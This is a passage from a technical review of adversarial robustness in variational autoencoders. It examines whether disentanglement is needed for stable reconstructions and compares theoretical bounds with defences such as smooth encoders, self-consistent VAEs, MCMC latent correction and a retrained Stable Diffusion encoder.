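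The most important limit is that training doesn't choose rotations at random. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, used the same pair of rotated networks to study why VAEs disentangle. They proved that the VAE objective has the same value for every rotation if the prior is symmetric and the encoder's noise can rotate with the code. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proved this for the β-VAE. Yet trained β-VAEs consistently line up their dimensions with the factors (*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, 2021).

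Rolínek and his colleagues traced this alignment to the requirement that noise be independent in each dimension. Their example is a linear decoder with two latent dimensions and three outputs. Noise adds 50 times its variance to the squared error in the first dimension, but only 3 times in the second. Reducing noise raises the KL term, and for a fixed KL term the product of the two standard deviations is roughly constant. If that product is 0.01, the lowest expected squared error is 0.245, reached with standard deviations of about 0.05 in the first dimension and 0.20 in the second. After a 45° rotation, the multipliers are 30.5 and 22.5. The encoder can no longer reduce the error much by allowing more noise in one dimension and less in the other, so the lowest expected squared error rises to 0.524.

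Training therefore favours codes in which some dimensions affect the image much more than others. The general theorem shows that, for a fixed KL term, noise causes the least reconstruction error when the latent dimensions change the output in mutually perpendicular directions. It assumes that each dimension either has little noise or is unused, and it approximates the decoder as linear around each code. When two dimensions have equally strong, perpendicular effects, every rotation of the pair gives the same error, so this mechanism doesn't favour any particular rotation.

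Rolínek and colleagues checked the explanation by training a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise. On the shapes data, its disentanglement score was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE. Comparing these two models would be a good test of whether disentanglement affects robustness, because they have the same kind of penalty but differ in disentanglement.

Changing the prior is another way to vary disentanglement. In 2018, Mathieu and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting on the shapes data and found that raising β did not improve disentanglement with the standard Gaussian prior. Giving each dimension of the prior its own variance did improve the disentanglement score, at the same reconstruction error. Comparing models with different priors but similar reconstructions would separate the effect of disentanglement from that of blur, which a β sweep can't easily do.

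### How much change a model can tolerate

The rotation argument compares two models but doesn't show how stable either is. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) derived the smallest perturbation that could disrupt a reconstruction.

They first needed a definition of failure that allows for the randomness of a sampled code. They call a model $f$ with a random output "r-robust" to a perturbation δ if

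$$P\big(\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert \le r\big) > \tfrac12.$$

A VAE passes the test if a sampled reconstruction of the perturbed image is more likely than not to be within a distance $r$ of the clean image's mean reconstruction. Several of the experiments on handwritten digits use $r = 4$, which for a 28 × 28 image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel.

The margin $R(x)$ is the size of perturbation, measured by its Euclidean length, below which the model is r-robust in every direction. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a sampled reconstruction of the clean image falls within $r$ of the mean reconstruction. The main theorem is

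$$R(x) \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\lVert J_\mu\rVert_F} \quad \text{to first order,}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise in any dimension. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. $\lVert J_\mu\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how strongly the mean code responds to the pixels.

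The proof assumes the worst possible decoder. The clean code, with its noise, decodes to an acceptable image with probability $p_0$. Shifting the mean code lowers this probability fastest when the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable codes is flat and perpendicular to the dimension with the least noise. Even then, the shift must reach $\sigma_{\min}\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$ before the probability drops to one half. Dividing this distance in latent space by the norm of the Jacobian converts it into a distance between images.

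For example, suppose the smallest noise level is 0.2, $p_0$ is 0.9 and the Jacobian's norm is 0.5. The margin is then at least 0.2 × 1.28 / 0.5, or about 0.51. An unclipped FGSM perturbation of a 28 × 28 image has a Euclidean length of 28ε, so the guarantee covers any ε up to about 0.018. Doubling the Jacobian's norm would halve this limit. Larger perturbations may still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

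The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The encoder's noise is Gaussian and independent in each dimension.
- The clean image already passes the test, so $p_0$ is above one half.
- The perturbation changes the mean code but not the noise level.
- The encoder is close to linear over the distance concerned. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, the result is exact as long as the perturbation stays within one linear piece.

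Camuto and colleagues checked the third assumption by attacking VAEs through the mean, the noise level or both, and found that most of the damage came through the mean.

They also estimated margins by attacking 25 images on each of five networks, and the bound was fairly close to these estimates. However, the estimates come from an optimised attack, and a failed attack makes a margin look larger than it is. The bound may also be too low, because the Frobenius norm adds up the encoder's response in all directions and an attacker can use only one direction at a time. If an encoder responds equally strongly in ten directions, the margin in the example could be about three times larger.

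The bound does not measure disentanglement. If the noise is equal in every dimension, rotating the code leaves the noise level, $p_0$ and the norm of the Jacobian unchanged, so LDS could fall from 1 to 0.5 without affecting the guarantee. Kim and Mnih's empty code also gets a perfect result under the bound, because its Jacobian is zero.

### When noise protects a reconstruction

Increasing the noise level raises the bound directly but also changes $p_0$, and the two effects can cancel, so noisier codes are not necessarily more robust. Suppose every code beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 0.3 decodes badly. With a noise level of 0.1, the boundary is three standard deviations away and the bound on the shift is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while with a noise level of 0.3, the boundary is one standard deviation away and the bound is still 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

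Noise helps when the bad codes form small pockets. Suppose a one-dimensional code has its mean at 0, and only codes between 0.20 and 0.21 decode badly. With almost no noise, an attacker can shift the code by 0.2 and reach the pocket. With a noise level of 0.5, a sampled code lands in the pocket less than 1% of the time, and the guaranteed shift rises to about 1.2. This protection disappears if the system decodes the mean instead of a sample, because the attacker can place the mean in the pocket.

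In their 2021 experiments on handwritten digits, Camuto and colleagues added a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation and trained each model with its added noise. The estimated margins grew with the noise. Some of this improvement may have come from the decoder, which could have learned during training to respond more smoothly to the code.

Too much noise makes the clean reconstruction unreliable. If the expected squared distance between sampled and mean reconstructions is $T$, then any $r$ above $\sqrt{2T}$ is enough for the clean image to pass. Camuto and colleagues call this condition necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. The smallest workable $r$ grew with β in their experiments, so even without an attack, a high-β model may pass at a loose tolerance but fail at a strict one.

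### What β does to the encoder

A second theorem in the same paper explains why a larger β makes codes noisier. For a fixed decoder, the distribution of codes that maximises the β-VAE objective is

$$q(z|x) \ \propto\ p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A larger β weakens the influence of the image, so the distribution moves towards the prior, which is usually much wider. The proof allows any distribution, whereas a real encoder can produce only Gaussians with independent noise. The theorem also doesn't describe how the decoder changes as β rises.

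A one-pixel model illustrates the effect numerically. Its decoder outputs $z$ as the pixel's value, with Gaussian noise of variance 1/99. For each β, the best encoder is Gaussian and has the following properties.

| β | Noise in the code (standard deviation) | Change in mean code per unit change in pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

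The code becomes noisier and responds less to the pixel. At β = 100, an attack changes the mean reconstruction half as much as it would change a perfect copy, but the reconstruction is also only half as bright as the image. The extra stability can't come from disentanglement, because with only one dimension and one factor there is nothing to disentangle.

For deep networks, Camuto and colleagues expect the encoder's Jacobian to shrink as β rises, because an approximation of the β-VAE objective contains the term $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert J_\mu(x)\,x\rVert^2$. This term penalises the product of the Jacobian and the image, so it directly limits the encoder's response in only one direction per image, and an attacker may use a different one. The approximation therefore makes a smaller Jacobian plausible but does not prove that its norm must fall.

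According to the main text, the measurements on digits agree with the prediction, because the noise increased, the norm of the Jacobian fell and the margins grew as β rose. According to captions in the appendix, the norm rises with β, which would shrink the margin. The captions are probably mistaken, since this rise is presented there as support for the theory.

### The most damaging direction

The bound uses one number for the encoder's overall sensitivity. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, looked at how the sensitivity differs between directions. A perturbation η that is tiny in pixels may move the code a long way, so they measure its size by the distance it moves the code. Averaged over the encoder's noise, the squared distance is approximately

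$$\eta^\top G\,\eta, \qquad G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation. The matrix $G$ is called a pullback metric because it carries the latent space's measure of distance back to the input space.

If the attacker can only use perturbations of a fixed Euclidean length, the most damaging direction is the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) Khan and Storkey prove this with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is exact for the quadratic approximation but does not cover larger perturbations, where the encoder's response may curve.

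In the two-pixel autoencoder from earlier, $G$ has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and eigenvalue 0 in the direction of the moving-target gradient, (0.8, −0.6).

A large move in latent space changes the reconstruction only if the decoder responds to it. Halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's leaves every reconstruction unchanged but divides the eigenvalues of $G$ by four. Khan and Storkey therefore also define a version that includes the decoder. It replaces $J_\mu^\top J_\mu$ with $J_\mu^\top G_z J_\mu$, where $G_z$ measures how strongly the output responds to each direction in latent space, and treats the noise term in the same way. With no sampling noise, this version is $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder. Rescaling or rotating the code doesn't affect it.

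Their 2022 experiments used a single step along the top eigenvector. On handwritten digits, clothing and celebrity photographs, steps of about 0.52 and 0.74 changed the reconstructions severely while leaving the inputs recognisable. They then trained β-VAEs with 50 values of β from 0.01 to 10 on the digits and again on the clothing, but didn't measure disentanglement. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and it took a larger step to raise the reconstruction error. The trend was the same when they included the decoder.

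Khan and Storkey also conclude that a larger β makes the encoder's sensitivity more even across directions, but their evidence is weaker. They treat a low entropy of the eigenvalues, $-\sum_k \lambda_k\log\lambda_k$, as a sign of evenness. If the eigenvalues are scaled to sum to 1, low entropy instead indicates unevenness. For example, two equal eigenvalues have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Without scaling, the entropy can fall just because every eigenvalue gets smaller.

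### When every pixel can move by ε

FGSM limits the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length, a case Khan and Storkey leave for future work. Their formula, $\eta^\top G\eta$, is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. The best small perturbation under this limit therefore has the same form as an FGSM perturbation, but FGSM may not find the right signs. A 28 × 28 image has $2^{784}$ possible sign patterns, too many to try one by one.

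The top eigenvector can be a poor guide to the best attack pattern when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose an encoder takes five pixels as input. Its first latent dimension is 2.1 times the first pixel, and its second is the sum of the other four. If the total length of the change is limited, the best attack changes only the first pixel, which moves the code by 2.1 per unit of length. Spreading the change evenly over the other four moves it by 2. But if each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the first pixel moves the code by at most 0.21, while the other four together can move it by 0.40. A per-pixel limit therefore makes directions that involve many pixels more dangerous.

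Models may therefore rank differently by their largest eigenvalue than by the damage from FGSM. A small largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ still limits the damage. To first order, changing each of $n$ pixels by at most ε moves the code by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n\lambda}$. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.04, this limit is 0.56.

From a small random start $u$, the gradient of the clean-reconstruction loss is $2J^\top Ju$. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $J^\top J$ is a standard way to find that matrix's top eigenvector. Taking the sign after each multiplication turns this into a search among the corners of the allowed perturbation box. Under the quadratic approximation, another step never reduces the damage, though the search can stop at a corner that isn't the most damaging. Plain FGSM from a random start takes only the first step of this search.

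Local geometry can also miss damage further from the clean image, which Ramanaik and colleagues designed GRILL to find.

### Overlapping codes and empty regions

A disentangling penalty could make reconstructions stable by making codes noisier, whether or not it disentangles them. For the β-VAE, the first step is proved. Mathieu and colleagues showed that when the prior and encoder are Gaussian, the β-VAE objective is equivalent, after rescaling the code and dropping a constant, to the ordinary VAE objective plus

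$$\frac{\beta-1}{2}\log|S(x)|,$$

where $S(x)$ is the covariance of the encoder's noise. The extra term rewards noise and takes no account of what each dimension represents. At β = 4, doubling the noise in one dimension adds about 2.1 to the objective. β can still affect disentanglement indirectly, through the mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues described.

The codes of different images overlap more as noise increases. If two images have mean codes 1 apart in a single dimension, their distributions barely overlap at a noise level of 0.1 but share about 32% of their probability at 0.5. The decoder then often receives a code that could have come from either image, and the output that minimizes the expected squared error is a weighted average of the two. An equal average adds 0.0025 to a pixel's squared error if the images differ by 0.1 at that pixel, and 0.25 if they differ by 1. Training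 can reduce this error by placing the codes of similar images close together and those of dissimilar images far apart.

Willetts and colleagues argue that this arrangement resists attack. Without noise, a powerful network can act as a lookup table, in which a small shift of the code can produce a completely different image. Noise forces neighbouring codes to decode to similar images. This part of the explanation is conjecture. It plausibly explains why the decoder becomes smoother, but it doesn't prove that the encoder moves the code less when an attacker alters the pixels. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap has no general definition, but for Gaussian encoders they suggest the mutual information between image and code as a good measure.

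The theorem about β doesn't cover total-correlation penalties, for which Willetts and colleagues have only a measurement on celebrity photographs at β = 10. The noise in the β-VAE's codes levelled off near its maximum, and the β-TCVAE's codes were noisier still. They attribute the robustness of their β-TCVAEs to the overlap this noise creates between codes, and say that it generally did not come from better disentanglement.

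Noise also fills gaps in latent space where the decoder would otherwise get no training. In the example with two codes 1 apart, a noise level of 0.1 makes the midpoint less than a hundred-thousandth as likely as either mean. At 0.5, the midpoint is slightly more likely than the means, so the decoder often trains on codes from there. Khan and Storkey blame such gaps for the vulnerability of VAEs. In their account, accurate reconstruction requires narrow distributions, and many narrow distributions can't combine into the smooth prior.

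Raising β doesn't always close the gap between the pooled codes and the prior. In 2018, Mathieu and colleagues trained VAEs with a prior made of four separate clusters. A larger β increased the overlap, but when β was too large, the pooled codes matched the prior less well because a single Gaussian can't take the shape of four clusters. With the standard Gaussian prior, a very large β produces a perfect match, but the code then contains no information.

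Khan and Storkey also tried to fill the gaps without raising β. They used mixup, which trains the VAE on weighted averages of pairs of images, and added a penalty if the code of an averaged image differed from the average of the two codes, or if the decoder did not turn the averaged code into the averaged image. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ fell for both digits and clothing. This is consistent with the idea that the gaps cause the vulnerability, but the penalty also pushes the encoder to change steadily between images, which could lower the eigenvalue even if the gaps remained.

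## Autoencoders made robust without a disentangling penalty

Khan and Storkey's mixup training made an encoder less sensitive without raising β. Between 2020 and 2025, other teams built defences specifically against attacks, mostly by training on perturbed images or by correcting the latent code afterwards. If one of these models resists a strong attack despite having an entangled code, disentanglement isn't necessary for robustness.

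### Training the encoder around each image

The VAE objective evaluates the encoder only at the training images. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (2020) that this makes codes fragile. They built a toy VAE with a short list of possible images and codes, so its encoder was a table of probabilities with one row per image. An image missing from the training data adds nothing to the objective, so its row depends only on the starting values. After training, the decoder was smooth but the encoder was not. A real encoder shares its weights across images, so training affects its output for unseen images too, but the objective still doesn't require nearby images to have nearby codes.

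To make the autoencoder more robust, the smooth encoder pairs each training image with a perturbed copy. Within a set limit, a PGD attack searches for the copy whose distribution over codes is furthest from the original's. A penalty then pulls the two distributions together. The reconstruction term uses only the original image, so the decoder's objective stays the same.

The penalty uses a Wasserstein divergence, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If we ignore an entropy term, two Gaussian codes with equal noise and means 0.1 apart have a squared distance of 0.01 at any noise level. The encoder therefore can't shrink the penalty just by adding noise, as it could with a KL divergence.

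Running PGD throughout training is expensive. A second defence, from Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, uses the decoder to supply the extra images. The model encodes an image as $z$, decodes $z$ into a new image and encodes that image as $z'$. An ordinary VAE often fails to recover the code it started from, and repeating the cycle makes the picture drift. The self-consistent VAE adds a term that rewards a high probability of $z'$ under

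$$p_\rho(z'|z) = \mathcal N\big(\rho z,\ (1-\rho^2)I\big),$$

where ρ is close to 1. An error of 0.2 in one dimension costs about 0.1 at ρ = 0.9 and about 1.0 at ρ = 0.99. The added terms treat the decoder as fixed, so they train only the encoder. Developers can also apply the method to a finished VAE without its original training data.

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) reprints results for both defences on handwritten digits in seven colours. The attacks targeted a classifier that takes the latent code as input.

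| Model | Digit accuracy, no attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, trained with ε = 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, trained with ε = 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Self-consistent VAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |

The first row comes from Kuzina and colleagues' experiments and the rest from the 2020 work, so the test conditions may differ, but the gaps are large. The smooth encoder trained at 0.1 loses its protection when the perturbation doubles, while the self-consistent VAE, which was trained without attacks, keeps about half its accuracy.

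In the same table, the defended models have a reconstruction error of about 1,370, compared with 261 for the ordinary VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the 2020 figures and had contacted the team about it. If the figures are correct, the added robustness came with much worse reconstruction.

### Tying attacked codes to clean ones

A later comparison gives a better idea of what these defences cost. In 2022, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues, in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, tested several of them alongside a new deterministic autoencoder, which maps each image to a single code instead of a distribution. They trained it on FGSM inputs, choosing the perturbation to maximise

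$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{with no pixel changing by more than } \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the encoder. A single step on this loss needs a random start, which the version of FGSM they adapted, by Wong and colleagues, already has.

The rest of the training loss shapes the codes. One part makes the values in each latent dimension follow a chosen prior, a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Another makes the attacked codes follow the same distribution as the clean ones. An attack that swapped the codes of two images would leave both distributions unchanged, so the loss also sets a target for the covariance between each clean code and its attacked counterpart. A coupling strength α controls this target.

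For a single dimension with variance 1, if clean and attacked codes have correlation α, their expected squared difference is $2(1-\alpha)$. This is 2 with no correlation and 0.1 at α = 0.95, the value the team used for digits.

They trained with FGSM but tested with optimised attacks, limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length to 1, 3 or 5. The table gives MS-SSIM for maximum-damage attacks with a limit of 3. An unclipped FGSM perturbation of their 32 × 32 digit images would have that length at an ε of about 0.094. The Lipschitz VAE, another earlier defence, limits how fast the outputs of the encoder and decoder can change as their inputs change.

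| Model | Digits: clean reconstruction and input | Digits: attacked and clean reconstructions | Faces: clean reconstruction and input | Faces: attacked and clean reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| β-VAE | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Lipschitz VAE | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
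| Self-consistent VAE | 0.92 | 0.65 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Saseendran and colleagues' autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The two disentangling penalties improved stability on both datasets, but training the encoder for robustness improved it much more. The smooth encoder and self-consistent VAE lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in clean similarity, far less than the 2020 reconstruction errors suggest. Saseendran and colleagues' own model reconstructed clean images better than the ordinary VAE. But they had to reimplement both 2020 defences, so these rows may understate how well those methods work.

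(The paper's text describes the attack scores as comparisons with the original image, while the column headings refer to its reconstruction. The headings are almost certainly right. At the smallest perturbation, the smooth encoder scores 0.97 on faces, and an attacked reconstruction is unlikely to resemble the original that closely when the clean one scores only 0.80.)

In an ablation on digits by Saseendran and colleagues, adversarial training with coupling improved robustness more than the clustered prior did. With the clustered prior but no adversarial training, the autoencoder scored 0.37 under the same attack. Adding FGSM inputs without coupling raised the score to 0.56, and coupling raised it to 0.82. The full method still scored 0.73 when a single Gaussian replaced the clusters.

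Training with PGD instead of FGSM raised the score only from 0.82 to 0.83 and took twice as long. FGSM inputs can therefore be good enough for training a defence, even though FGSM is often too weak for testing one. Setting α to 1 also gave 0.83 but made newly generated images slightly less realistic.

### Retraining the encoder of an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images into codes, which a diffusion model then works on. The diffusion model has learned to use particular codes, so a defence that rearranges the latent space would break the generator.

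Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, avoided this by retraining only the encoder and adding a loss that keeps its codes for clean images close to the old ones. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run ten steps of PGD, with ε at 8/255, to increase the difference between the reconstruction of the perturbed image and the clean original. This difference combines squared error and LPIPS.
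2. Adjust the encoder to reduce the same difference.
3. Add an "originality" loss, which compares the encoder's outputs for the clean image with those of the original encoder:

$$\lVert \mu-\mu_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \log\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2.$$

The attack uses a fixed target. The retraining loss has no KL term or total-correlation penalty, so the added robustness can't come from a larger β. Retraining on 100,000 images took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

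The comparison with the original encoder was mixed for clean photographs. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

| Encoder | SSIM | LPIPS | FID of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| Retrained with originality loss | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| Retrained without originality loss | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

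SSIM and FID improved with the full method, while LPIPS got slightly worse. Without the originality loss, SSIM was even higher but FID and LPIPS were much worse, so anyone choosing by SSIM alone would have picked the wrong encoder. Lee and colleagues credit adversarial training for the gains in fidelity. But their main ablations don't include an encoder retrained on clean images with the same loss, so some of the improvement may have come from further training for reconstruction.

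They tested robustness with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, tools that perturb images to prevent others from editing or imitating them. On images perturbed by PhotoGuard, retraining raised the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.59 to 0.76 and lowered LPIPS from 0.67 to 0.32. Reducing the weight on the originality loss improved both figures further, but risked moving the codes of clean images away from those the generator was trained on.

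The benefit extended to image editing. Lee and colleagues edited protected and unprotected versions of 100 images and measured the distance between the results by FID. With the robust encoder, this distance fell from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist, and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. A robust encoder therefore also weakens tools that artists use to protect their work.

The team also tested Nightshade, an attack that poisons training data so that an image generator prompted for one thing produces another. With the original encoder, a small number of poisoned images was enough to make a model produce cars when prompted for cakes. The retrained encoder kept the attack's success rate low, even for perturbations larger than those used in training.

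These tools do more than take one gradient step, but the main results don't include an attack recomputed for the retrained encoder. Perturbations designed for the old encoder may miss weaknesses in the new one. The results show that existing attacks lose much of their effect, but not that the new encoder resists an attacker who knows about the defence.

The new element of this method is the combination of PGD training and a loss that keeps the encoder compatible with an existing generator. Lee and colleagues call it the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs, but the smooth encoder already used PGD in training in 2020.

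### Correcting the code after the attack

In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues left the encoder and decoder unchanged and corrected the attacked code before decoding it. They reasoned that an attack moves the code so that it no longer matches the image. A perturbed picture of a 4 still looks like a 4, so if its code decodes to a 9, comparing the decoder's output with the picture can reveal the mismatch.

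Their defence uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution through a long series of random moves. It works as follows:

1. Encode the received image $x^a$ and sample a code $z$.
2. Draw a random momentum and move the code in short steps, guided by the gradient of $\log p(x^a|z)+\log p(z)$.
3. Accept or reject the new code at random, with probabilities that make the codes follow the posterior $p(z|x^a)$ in the long run.
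4. Repeat the second and third steps, usually 500 or 1,000 times, and decode the final code.

The two-pixel autoencoder shows what sampling can repair when the encoder has weights (1.4, 0.2), which don't match the decoder. If the decoder's noise is small enough to ignore the prior, the posterior for the input (1, 0.5) is centred on a code of 1.00. Adding (+0.1, −0.1) to the input shifts the encoder's code by 0.12 but the centre of the posterior by only 0.02, so sampling removes most of the damage. Adding (+0.1, +0.1) shifts the encoder's code by 0.16 and the centre of the posterior by 0.14, so sampling hardly helps, because the perturbation has changed the part of the image that the decoder can reproduce.

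The attacks used 50 steps of PGD to move the code as far as possible, with ten random starts for each of 50 images. The table gives the MS-SSIM between clean and attacked reconstructions at ε = 0.1, before and after the correction.

| Model | Digits | Clothing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.96 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.92 |
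| β-TCVAE | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.35 → 0.96 |

For the β-VAE on coloured digits, another table in the paper lists 0.75 before the correction. These penalised models are the most robust of those trained with β at 2, 5 and 10. Even so, without the correction they beat the ordinary VAE only on some datasets. With the correction, the ordinary VAE matched or beat both of them on all three datasets. The same was true at ε = 0.2. The correction also made the multi-level NVAE more robust on digits and celebrity photographs.

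Clean reconstructions also improved, because sampling finds codes that fit the image better than the encoder's initial code. On digits, the reconstruction error fell from 579 to 478, whereas the β-VAE's was 824. But the correction is a poor choice for systems that classify the code, because accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 76% for digits and from 100% to 42% for coloured digits. The classifier had been trained on the encoder's mean codes, and the sampled codes may have differed too much from those.

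Sampling is also slow. For a digit, 500 rounds raised the processing time from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.05. For a celebrity photograph in NVAE, 1,000 rounds raised it from 0.4 seconds to 63. On both kinds of digits, most of the benefit came within the first 100 rounds. Running 100 rounds on NVAE would take 6.5 seconds.

An attacker who knows about the correction can include it in the attack. When Kuzina and colleagues tried this, the clean and attacked reconstructions were about as similar as the clean and attacked inputs, so the model no longer magnified the change. At large ε the attack began to change the digit itself, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9, as one would expect if the defence worked. However, each gradient step ran a new random chain, which makes the gradient noisy, and the team notes that it didn't try the more sophisticated attacks that have broken classifier defences.

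### Whether disentanglement is necessary

Neither Kuzina and colleagues nor Saseendran and colleagues computed a disentanglement score, and the main experiments by Lee and colleagues don't include one. Taken alone, their results show that a model can become robust without a larger β or a total-correlation penalty, but its code could still have become disentangled for other reasons.

The loss of Saseendran and colleagues' robust autoencoder sets a target for the covariance between latent dimensions, which is zero in the version with a single Gaussian. One of the disentangling methods that Locatello and colleagues tested also penalises correlation between dimensions. The robust autoencoder might therefore be more disentangled than an ordinary one, although the ablation suggests that most of its robustness came from the FGSM inputs and the coupling.

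By the rotation argument from the previous section, a rotated copy of this autoencoder is entangled and exactly as robust, even if the original's code is disentangled. The encoder adds no noise, so unequal noise doesn't complicate the argument. Disentanglement is therefore not necessary for a robust reconstruction.

A disentangling penalty could still help in some models or tasks. In Kuzina and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the attacker also tried to change the colour a classifier predicted from the code. After the correction, at ε = 0.1, the classifier resisted 81% of attacks on the β-TCVAE and 68% on the ordinary VAE. At ε = 0.2, it resisted 72% and 62%. The penalty improved robustness here beyond the correction alone, but without a disentanglement score, it isn't clear that disentanglement was the reason.

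A more direct test would be to give Rolínek and colleagues' two β-VAEs, one with correlated noise and one without, the same adversarial training and check whether the more disentangled one is still more robust.
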